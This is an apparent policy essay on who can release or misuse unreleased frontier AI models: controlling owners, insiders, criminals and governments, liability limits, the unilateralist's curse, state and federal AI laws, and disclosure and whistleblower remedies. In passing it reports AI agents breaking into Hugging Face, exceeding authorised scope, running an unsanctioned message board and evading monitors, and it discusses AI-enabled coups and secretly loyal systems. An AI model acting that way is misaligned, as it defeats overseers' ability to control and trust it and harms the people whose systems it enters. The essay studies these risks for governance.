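Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.4% of Meta on 1 October 2026 but held about 60.6% of its votes, because nearly all his shares carry ten votes each, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. Later that month Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares so that it could raise money for AI without weakening his control. Other shareholders had no vote on the plan because Zuckerberg could approve it alone, according to Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026). A committee of directors had proposed converting his ten-vote shares into ordinary ones if he died, became disabled, left the company or gave up much of his stake, but he indicated that he would not support this.

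Mark Zuckerberg was not about to lose his majority of Meta's votes. Clubic's *13,4 % du capital, 60,6 % des voix* (2026) reports an estimate by Moelis, the bank advising the committee, that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares over several years before he fell below half the votes.

Elon Musk has firmer control over SpaceX, which acquired his AI company xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for its first public sale of shares, estimated that he would have about 82.4% of the votes after the sale. He could also elect a majority of the board through his special shares alone.

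SpaceX investors who disagreed with Elon Musk would struggle to sue. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* explains that shareholders who together hold less than 3% of the stock cannot bring a lawsuit, and that the rest must use private arbitration and cannot join a class action. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Mint mentions, 3% would be worth about $45 billion. By contrast, Musk said in 2025 that he wanted enough control of Tesla, his car company, to steer it well, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

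Even shareholders who can sue may win only money. When Google planned to issue non-voting shares in 2012, investors sued in Delaware. Google settled by agreeing to compensate them if the new shares traded at much of a discount, and then issued the shares.

An owner still depends on people who are not shareholders. Employees can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, and officials can intervene, as they did in June by placing export controls on Mythos 5. These checks work only if somebody learns of the plan in time, and employees lose much of their leverage once AI agents can do their work.

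The financial rewards for success can be very large. Musk could receive up to 1 billion more shares if he meets certain goals, including a settlement of at least a million people on Mars, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX Filing Reveals $4.28 Billion Loss, Musk’s Tight Grip* (2026). At the expected offering price of $135, those shares would be worth $135 billion. Such an award encourages risk because it rewards success without penalizing failure, although the shares he already owns would lose value in a disaster. These figures show only that other shareholders could not stop either man from releasing a system he believed to be dangerous, and are not evidence that he would do so.

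### Insiders and criminals

An insider may sell secrets for a small fraction of what they are worth. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing files about the computer systems Google uses to train its models. The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm* reports that prosecutors say a Chinese company was secretly paying him $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. The salary comes to about $178,000 a year, while training a frontier model cost close to $1 billion in 2025. A buyer could offer an insider many times Ding's alleged salary and still save most of the cost of building a model.

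According to HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*, the indictment alleged that Ding uploaded more than 500 files over almost a year. For some of that time he was working in China while a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building. He also started his own AI company. The charges did not concern model weights, but someone who could take 500 confidential files unnoticed might also have been able to take weights if he had access to them.

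In a more recent case, the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, Abdulrahman Alfozan, in October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. OpenAI said it had used its own models to trace the device to an employee who had planted it a few days earlier. Quinn reports in *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters* that the company had no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer data. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but Asianet Newsable notes that he did not call it state-sponsored. The public accounts give no motive, so money may not have been the reason.

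The employer is the main obstacle for an insider. Stix and colleagues recommend tiered access, so that staff can use a powerful internal model only as far as their work requires. An insider who gets past such limits has more to fear from prison than from a lawsuit. Each of the four counts against Ding carried up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, which a wealthy buyer could easily reimburse.

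Criminals who want a ransom need victims who survive and can pay, so they have no interest in a worldwide catastrophe. They also have little reason to spend money on containing an attack. Stealing frontier weights would be hard and running them would take specialised chips, so an open-weight model is the easier choice for most criminals. Companies that rent out computers can cut off a criminal they identify, and police can make an arrest if the suspect is in a country that cooperates.

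Stolen weights are also unusually easy to resell. A thief can sell the same file to twenty buyers and keep a copy, and each buyer can do the same. Each sale adds to the number of people who could release the model, even if the thief never runs it.

### Losses that fall on other people

The economist Steven Shavell analysed a general form of this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person is "judgment proof" if they cannot pay for all the harm a court holds them responsible for. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Having to pay $100,000 deters that person no more than having to pay $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose. A company with assets of $100 million might likewise build a nuclear power plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because other people would bear most of those losses.

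A frontier model could create a much larger mismatch. Suppose an owner would gain $10 billion from releasing a system if nothing went wrong, and could lose at most $50 billion in a disaster. Other people would gain $100 billion if the release went well and lose $10 trillion if it did not. These numbers are invented, and *p* is the probability of disaster. Release pays the owner if

(1 − *p*) × $10 billion > *p* × $50 billion,

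which holds when *p* is below about 17%. For society as a whole, the gain is $110 billion and the harm is $10 trillion. (If victims receive the owner's $50 billion as compensation, it only moves the loss from one person to another.) Release pays society if

(1 − *p*) × $110 billion > *p* × $10,000 billion,

which holds only when *p* is below about 1.1%. At a risk of 5%, the owner could expect to gain $7 billion on average, while society could expect to lose about $396 billion.

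The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Who decides, and what they can gain or lose | Release pays them if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| The owner in the example | 17% |
| An owner who could lose $225 billion, roughly Zuckerberg's estimated fortune | 4.3% |
| The owner in the example, if waiting would cost $5 billion in customers lost to a rival | 25% |
| An owner able and obliged to pay for the full $10 trillion of harm | 0.1% |
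| An insider offered $10 million, with $2 million to lose | 83% |
| Society as a whole | 1.1% |

An owner who had to pay for all the harm would be more cautious than is best for society, because $100 billion of the benefit goes to other people. Such an owner would refuse to release a system with a 0.5% risk, even though society would gain from the release on average. Unlimited liability would therefore prevent some worthwhile releases as well as reckless ones.

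The second row probably overstates what a very rich owner would lose. The law generally protects shareholders from having to pay a company's debts, so a court could take everything Meta owned without taking Zuckerberg's other property. His 13.4% stake doesn't change the threshold by itself, since he would receive the same share of a gain as of a loss. It matters more when he would receive all of a reward, such as being the person who built superintelligence, but bear less than a seventh of any fall in the company's value. The new non-voting shares would let him reduce that fraction without giving up votes.

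An owner may also fear things other than losing money, such as prison or disgrace, and a disaster that killed millions might kill the owner's family. These fears lower the threshold, perhaps by a lot. Wishful thinking works in the opposite direction, because the owner who estimates *p* stands to gain if the estimate is low.

### Could better liability rules close the gap?

Shavell compares two ways of holding people responsible. Under strict liability, they pay whenever they cause harm. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took too little care. If the person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm could spend $4,000 to cut the chance of an accident from 15% to 5%, the precaution would be worth taking, because it would reduce the expected harm by $10,000. Under strict liability, this person would lose money by taking it, because their own expected payment would fall by only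 $3,000, from $4,500 to $1,500. Under a negligence rule, they would come out ahead, because someone who takes proper care pays nothing for the harm and so saves the full $4,500.

A negligence rule is therefore better at getting people with limited assets to take precautions, but it does less to stop them from undertaking something too dangerous. A company that had tested its model thoroughly might owe nothing for a disaster, unless a court found that releasing the model at all was negligent.

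Compulsory insurance is another possible remedy. People with few assets have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, 70% of the price of a $100,000 policy would go towards losses that the buyer could never have paid. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that making people insure tends to reduce risk if insurers can observe how careful they are. If insurers can't, the policy can make people less careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm they cause. An insurer would find it hard to judge how careful a company was with a secret model. It also couldn't pay a $10 trillion claim in full.

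Liability affects the owner much more than it affects insiders or criminals. This is somewhat reassuring, because the owner usually has the most capable model.

### When any one of several people can release

The calculation so far covers a single decision-maker, but several companies may soon hold equally dangerous systems, and several people in each may be able to copy the weights. If each of five holders independently has a 10% chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one does is again about 41%. With ten holders, it is about 65%.

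Someone with unselfish motives could also release a dangerous system. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine people who all want what is best for everyone but make some error in estimating an action's consequences. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. An auction has a similar effect, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

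In the model, each person's estimate of the value of release is the true value plus a random error that follows a bell curve. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation (typical size) of 1, one person acting alone would wrongly release about 16% of the time. With four people who could each act alone, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 50%.

If each of the four also expected a private gain worth half a unit, the chance that at least one would release would rise from about 50% to about 77%. These calculations assume that people make their mistakes independently. Rival companies may not, because their staff read the same research and use similar tests. The chance of a release would then be lower than these figures, but more companies might make the same mistake at once.

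Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the curse. People could share their evidence, or hold a vote and accept the result. Someone who cannot consult the others could ask why none of them has acted, and demand stronger evidence before going ahead alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that people who reason this way largely escape the problem. But these remedies are for people who care about the common good. Someone who wants only money has no reason to be troubled by the others' restraint, and may see it as a chance to be first.

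The main objection is that important progress has often come from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and his co-authors themselves mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret Pentagon documents about the Vietnam War. They concede that it is unclear whether their principle would have improved history on the whole, but reply that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, and that past societies may have had too much deference to begin with. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes their concession.

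The objection is stronger for some kinds of release than for others. An insider who published test results showing that a secret model was dangerous would be doing something like what Ellsberg did, and others could then judge the evidence. Posting the weights, however, would give everyone access to the dangerous model.

Companies can reverse the unilateralist's curse by requiring several people to agree to a release. If all five members of a committee had to approve, and each independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance of release would be one in 100,000. Bostrom and colleagues point out that vetoes also create a bias, because the most pessimistic member decides and may block good projects. When a release can't be undone, wrongly blocking it is a safer mistake than wrongly allowing it. A committee doesn't provide this protection if a controlling owner can replace its members.

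### When the prize is power

An owner might want power more than money. In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the people most likely to attempt one are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They warn that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They are concerned about exclusive access to dangerous abilities, AI workers that obey only an institution's leader, and hidden loyalties built into a system during its development.

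Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, describes three ways to seize power. Plotters could subvert a country's existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. A head of state is best placed to take the third route because they already have legal authority and need only escape its limits. An AI company's owner, who has no soldiers, would find it easier to make the AI systems that the army buys secretly loyal to them than to raise an army. A single engineer might be able to do the same, but would have far less chance of controlling what followed.

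Liability does almost nothing to deter a coup, because nobody can sue a person who has taken over the courts. To prevent one, Forethought recommends that companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the strongest models with several groups, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of Forethought's report added that a human coup would make it easier for a misaligned AI system to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to control it. If that is right, even someone who cared only about personal power would have a selfish reason to worry about alignment, though they might not act on it.

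### Are companies that seek profit reckless?

Anthropic provided some evidence for this charge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the third row of the table, in which an owner accepts more risk for fear of losing customers to a rival. It also resembles the official's argument that holding back alone only changes who gets there first.

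But the pledge was about development, and two months later Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview from the public. A company can weaken its promises and still behave cautiously, but outsiders then have to rely on its judgement each time.

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal. A company that cared only about next month's revenue would have been more likely to release it.

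OpenAI's decision to shelve the public release may still have been good business. Few companies want to buy an agent that might enter someone else's network without permission, and OpenAI had spent the summer explaining how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A company acting for profit has good reason to fix faults that customers would notice, but much less reason to guard against a rare disaster whose victims would mostly be strangers. A decision to shelve an unreliable product is therefore poor evidence of how a company would handle a reliable one with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Staff might also keep using a model whose public release has been shelved. OpenAI showed less caution before the Hugging Face break-in, when it failed to act on the warnings.

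Neither case shows what a controlling owner would do. No one person has voting control of Anthropic or OpenAI in the way one does at Meta, so executives there have to persuade others, and the decision may reflect internal debate more than anyone's wish for profit. The evidence suggests that commercial companies sometimes hold back a model even when doing so hurts their business, but it doesn't show that they would do so with a rival close behind.

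### What oversight would a government face?

The next table compares private actors with a democratic government. A dictatorship would look more like a controlling owner with an army.

| | Controlling owner | Insider or criminal | Democratic government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Votes attached to shares | None | Elections and law, although voters may not know of a secret programme |
| Secrecy powers | Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements | Concealment only | Classification, with prison for some leaks |
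| Courts | Can hear suits and prosecutions, although SpaceX's investors face limits | Can convict a suspect whom police can reach | Often defer to officials on national security |
| Boards | Directors whom the owner can elect | None, but an employer can restrict an insider's access | Legislators and inspectors, if officials tell them |
| Liability | Usually ends at the company's assets | Few assets, so prison is the main threat | Often immune from lawsuits, but can use taxes to compensate victims |
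| Resources | Up to $145 billion of investment at Meta in 2026 | A salary, a bribe or criminal earnings | Taxes, armed forces and intelligence agencies |

A government has more right than a private owner to decide for its citizens, and it can raise far more money to repair the damage. But it is not obviously better at taking the harm into account. The officials who approve a release would rarely bear the losses from a disaster themselves. Foreigners who might suffer from it have no vote, so the government leaves their losses out of its decision, much as an owner acting for profit leaves out losses to strangers.

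A profit-seeking owner and a government differ more in their motives than in the risks they might accept. The owner in the example releases the system if the risk of disaster is below 17%. In the earlier release-or-wait calculation, the government's limit was 20%, even though it counted the full harm of a disaster, because it feared a rival's victory. Making the owner pay for more of the harm would lower the owner's limit. It would have little effect on the government's limit, which depends on what officials believe about the rival, so inspections and agreements would help more. Warning either one that a rival is close raises its limit.

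### When an owner supplies the state

A person acting for profit and a government can also work together, as when a company sells a dangerous system to a government that wants to use it. Anthropic's engineers at the NSA are an early example of such close ties, although nobody has shown that Mythos was used in live hacking. The company supplies a model that the government could not build, and the government has the legal authority to use it and the power to keep the arrangement secret. If the government wants less caution than the company does, it can threaten the company's contracts, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, whereas a more compliant company would not resist in the first place.

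Government work can also reduce an owner's potential losses. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from some lawsuits over faulty designs, provided that the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of the dangers it knew about. It is uncertain how this would apply to an AI agent, whose behaviour nobody can specify precisely. But if a contract or a court cut the owner's maximum loss in the example from $50 billion to $5 billion, the owner would expect to profit from release at any risk below 67%.

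Stix and colleagues also mention that companies might merge with government projects or come under partial state control. They do not analyse this possibility, but expect most of the dangers of internal deployment to remain. Such a merger could remove the owner's private gain and put elected officials in charge. It could also put the company's staff under secrecy laws, so that an engineer who now risks losing their job by speaking out would risk prison.

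Governments can also hire insiders and criminals. A government that wants a rival's model can pay an engineer to copy it, and one that wants to damage a rival can pay a gang to carry out the attack. The person it pays may not know the larger purpose. The government gets what it wanted and can deny involvement, while the engineer or the gang faces criminal charges.

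## Who can see, question or stop a model that is not public?

A company that keeps a model to itself avoids scrutiny from customers, independent researchers and most journalists, but it no longer avoids the law entirely. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover some internal use of frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act probably covers some too. These laws mainly give officials information and little power to stop a model, and they barely apply to models that governments run themselves.

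### Which duties begin before release?

The three state laws share much of their wording. Each covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so use by a company's own staff does not count as deployment.

California's law, SB 53, is already in force. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover internal use, the chance that a model evades its overseers, and the security of unreleased weights. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer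 must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

A company must publish a report on a model only when it deploys that model, so it need not publish one on a model like Model 2 while only its staff use it. A release restricted to partners also requires a report, unless the partners' main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This exception matters for models like Mythos Preview, which early-access customers were using before Anthropic published the model's system card.

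New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without first filing a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The duty therefore begins with development, but the company does not have to list its models.

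The ownership rule also has a gap for publicly traded companies. They need only name owners of 50% or more, while a privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. Mark Zuckerberg holds 13.4% of Meta's shares and most of its votes, so Meta might not have to name him unless officials count votes as an ownership interest.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a similar filing from 2027. From 2028 it also requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor can read unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. But the auditor checks whether the company follows the law and its own framework, not whether its models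 are safe.

It is less certain whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains that the Act covers systems a company puts into service for its "own use", but its rules for general-purpose models refer to models on the market. An explanatory passage in the Act treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal agent with tools and access to company computers would usually fit this description. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but the paper argues that this exemption should not cover a model that speeds up commercial development.

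| Law | Duties that do not depend on release | Duties that begin at release |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, summaries of internal risks, incident reports within 15 days | Public report on the model |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same, but incident reports within 72 hours, and a filing before development | Public report on the model |
| Illinois SB 315, in stages from 2027 | The same as New York, with yearly audits from 2028 | Public report on the model |
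| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | High-level safety framework, serious-incident reports | Detailed report to regulators on the model |

The EU row follows the paper's account of the Code, a voluntary set of rules that companies can use to comply with the Act. That account is hard to reconcile with the paper's own reading of the Act. If using a model internally can count as putting it on the market, companies might have to submit a detailed report for some internal models too.

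### What can regulators do with the information?

Regulators cannot easily check what companies tell them. Laws in California and New York require summaries, but not the test results behind them. Both laws call for a company to review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" within the company, but neither defines the word. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* gives the example of a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model's abilities could be very different, even though the company judged each change too small to report.

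A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. The same paper compares this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans before they test a drug on people.

The power to stop a model is even weaker. California's SB 53 gives no official the power to order a company to stop using a model. The state's attorney general can sue a company for up to $1 million per violation, and New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The owner in the earlier example stood to gain $10 billion from a release, 10,000 times California's maximum fine per violation. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but it is doubtful that this would help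 with a model that has never been sold.

The public learns less than the regulators do. All three states exempt incident reports and internal-risk summaries from their public records laws, and will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents. This protects trade secrets and security details, but it also means a voter in California could not find out from the state whether a particular company was using a dangerous model internally.

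### Many serious incidents would not count

The state laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold for such a risk is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test meant to provoke such deception and its conduct shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

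Under this definition, if a foreign intelligence service copied a company's weights, the company would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. That is a serious omission, because officials could do most to limit the damage before then. The break-in at Hugging Face probably would not have counted either, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The agents' unsanctioned message board might fall under the rule on deception, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute every part of that claim.

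New York and Illinois require faster reports than California and also make the deadline harder to delay. Their 72 hours can start when a company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, even if it has not made a formal finding. Failures to notice incidents accounted for most of the delay in 2026, and a deadline does not prevent those.

### What covers a government's own models?

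The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. Laws in California, New York and Illinois have a similar effect. All three exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois count only nongovernmental persons as developers. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a secrecy clause in an agreement with the NSA could override a company's duty to report to the state.

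A US state has good reasons not to regulate the country's armed forces, and little power to do so. American oversight of these models therefore depends on Congress, inspectors and the agencies' own rules.

Federal law requires intelligence agencies to keep the intelligence committees of Congress "fully and currently informed" of their activities. This duty is broad enough to cover a dangerous unreleased model, but the committees rely on the agencies to tell them about it. The Defense Department must notify Congress of a sensitive military cyber operation within 48 hours, so Congress may learn of it only after it is over. The president must approve covert action in a written finding, and in exceptional cases may tell only eight congressional leaders about it. The rules on covert action don't apply to secret military cyber operations, because a 2018 law treats them as traditional military activity.

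Inspectors general work inside agencies and can demand records. An intelligence employee with an urgent concern can report it to one and, through that office, to Congress. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and Donald Trump dismissed the Defense Department's and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

The department's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires them to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review some weapons before development and again before use. But the directive, as revised in 2023, does not cover cyber capabilities, so the Army's self-copying agent, ECHOTRIBBLE, would fall outside the policy that seems most relevant to it. Lawyers would still have to review it as a weapon, and commanders would need authority for each operation.

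### How Washington came to control access

In 2026 the federal government did more than the states to decide who could use a frontier model, although it had no general AI law. In late May the White House seemed ready to sign an executive order and had invited leading AI executives, but it abruptly postponed the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). President Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners got it. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

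The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to be a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government early access and work with officials to choose the next group of users. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that nothing in the section setting out this process authorises mandatory licensing.

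Later that month the government nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was consistent with the order, whose disclaimer limits only one of its own sections and leaves the government's other powers intact. But it changed what "voluntary" meant in practice, because developers deciding whether to cooperate now knew that officials could block a model anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also started with limited access. When talks are private and the scheme is voluntary, outsiders can struggle to tell whether the company or the government chose such a limit.

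Officials finished the framework for these reviews on 1 August but did not publish it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House showed it only to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to ask for its release. Opponents of the secrecy have also gone to court.

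On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. The Associated Press described it as the companies' promise to police themselves, and no court can enforce it. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo.

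### Does this only move the secrecy?

The security case for federal control is strong when the risk is hacking. The NSA knows about foreign threats that a company cannot see, and can judge whether a model would give attackers something new. Early access lets defenders fix flaws first, and the June order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate those fixes. Developers would also find it harder to train a model to pass a classified test. The Pentagon's argument that elected officials, rather than companies, should decide applies here as well.

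The objection to this scheme is that the officials who run it may want to use the models as weapons. The NSA decides which models the scheme covers, and it also breaks into foreign networks. With 30 days of early access, it could find software flaws and keep some of them for its own use, as it did with the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. The order requires limits on how the government uses a model during this period, but outsiders can't read those limits while the framework is unpublished. The same concern applies to Clayton, who oversees the companies and also heads the intelligence agencies that use their models.

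There is a good case for keeping test questions secret, but it is hard to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing who qualifies for review, how long it takes and what agencies may do with a model in the meantime. Public rules on those points would help small developers, who now have to guess, and would give Congress a standard for judging what the agencies do.

The scheme also misses part of the danger from secret models. Its threshold is based on cyber skills, so a model that was unusually good at biology or AI research might not qualify. The government's 30 days of early access come before a planned release to other partners. If a company never planned to release a model, it could still ask whether the model was covered, but the early access would never begin.

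### What should a company disclose, and to whom?

Existing law requires much less openness than Kokotajlo proposes, because most of what companies must write about internal models goes to officials in confidence. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* turns the general idea of openness into questions a regulator could ask a company. The paper includes models that are also on sale if staff use them for sensitive work such as training other models. Otherwise, a company could avoid the questions by selling the model.

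| Category | Examples of what to disclose | What a rival or attacker might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; how the model differs from public ones | That a new training run has succeeded, or where computing power is going |
| Usage | Tasks; how long agents work unsupervised; share of changes to training that an expert reviews | Working methods, or a new use for AI |
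| Safety measures | Monitoring, and attempts to fool it | How to evade the monitors |
| Governance | Who has access; forbidden uses; responses to alarming behaviour | Probably little |

The paper proposes giving the public summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Companies could report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first, and could briefly withhold information about a model's origins. This would greatly reduce how much rivals could copy.

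Disclosure could also speed up the race. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power from serving customers to internal research, competitors might feel compelled to do the same. The paper suggests giving such figures to regulators privately. That would protect the company's plans, but it would also hide from the public one of the clearest signs that automated research was accelerating. Exact figures matter less than the direction of change, so publishing rough figures after a delay seems a reasonable compromise.

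### People who can look for themselves

A written disclosure contains only what the company noticed and chose to include. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

Experience suggests that outside evaluators find weaknesses when they are given access. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. Government testers in Britain and the United States found ways past safeguards after Anthropic and OpenAI gave them access to non-public versions of their systems. An evaluator bound by confidentiality also reveals little to competitors. But a company that invites evaluators can restrict what they see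 or send them away, and a controlling owner could do either without persuading anyone else. Evaluators would be more independent if a law guaranteed their access and let them report directly to a regulator.

Employees see more than any visitor, and SB 53 protects those responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The list does not include journalists. If a protected employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law.

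Large companies in California must also accept anonymous internal reports, update the employee monthly and inform directors every quarter. These requirements are already in California's SB 53, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents them as an Illinois addition. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. California's law is especially useful against a reckless owner because an officer or director whom an employee accuses does not automatically receive the quarterly report. The other directors still receive it, although they may owe their seats to that person.

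These remedies reach different people:

| Remedy | Whom it binds | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure of abilities and safety evidence | Mostly nobody, before release | A company stays silent |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies that have promised access | An owner or board ends the arrangement |
| Whistleblower protection | Companies and their managers | Secrecy laws cover the work |
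| Incident reporting | Companies | The harm is too small, or nobody notices it |
| The US–China channel | Two governments, loosely | Either one says nothing |

An engineer on a classified project has to use the intelligence agencies' own procedures, so none of the remedies aimed at companies would do much about a system that a government had built or taken over.

### Telling a rival government

After a September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China, according to Axios. Of these measures, only this one directly concerns two states that might release a dangerous system against each other.

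The channel could help most after an accident. If an American agent accidentally entered a Chinese power company's network, a quick warning might help engineers stop it and persuade Chinese leaders that it was not the start of an attack. But by sending the warning, the American government would admit to an operation and might reveal how the agent worked. A government would be more willing to do this once the damage was obvious than in the first hours, when a warning would be most useful.

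The channel is less useful for preventing a deliberate release, which depends on what each country believes about the other's hidden project. A dishonest government would say its project was harmless just as readily as an honest one would. To change a suspicious rival's estimate, a government would have to let the rival check something, such as how a data centre was using its chips, and neither country has agreed to that.
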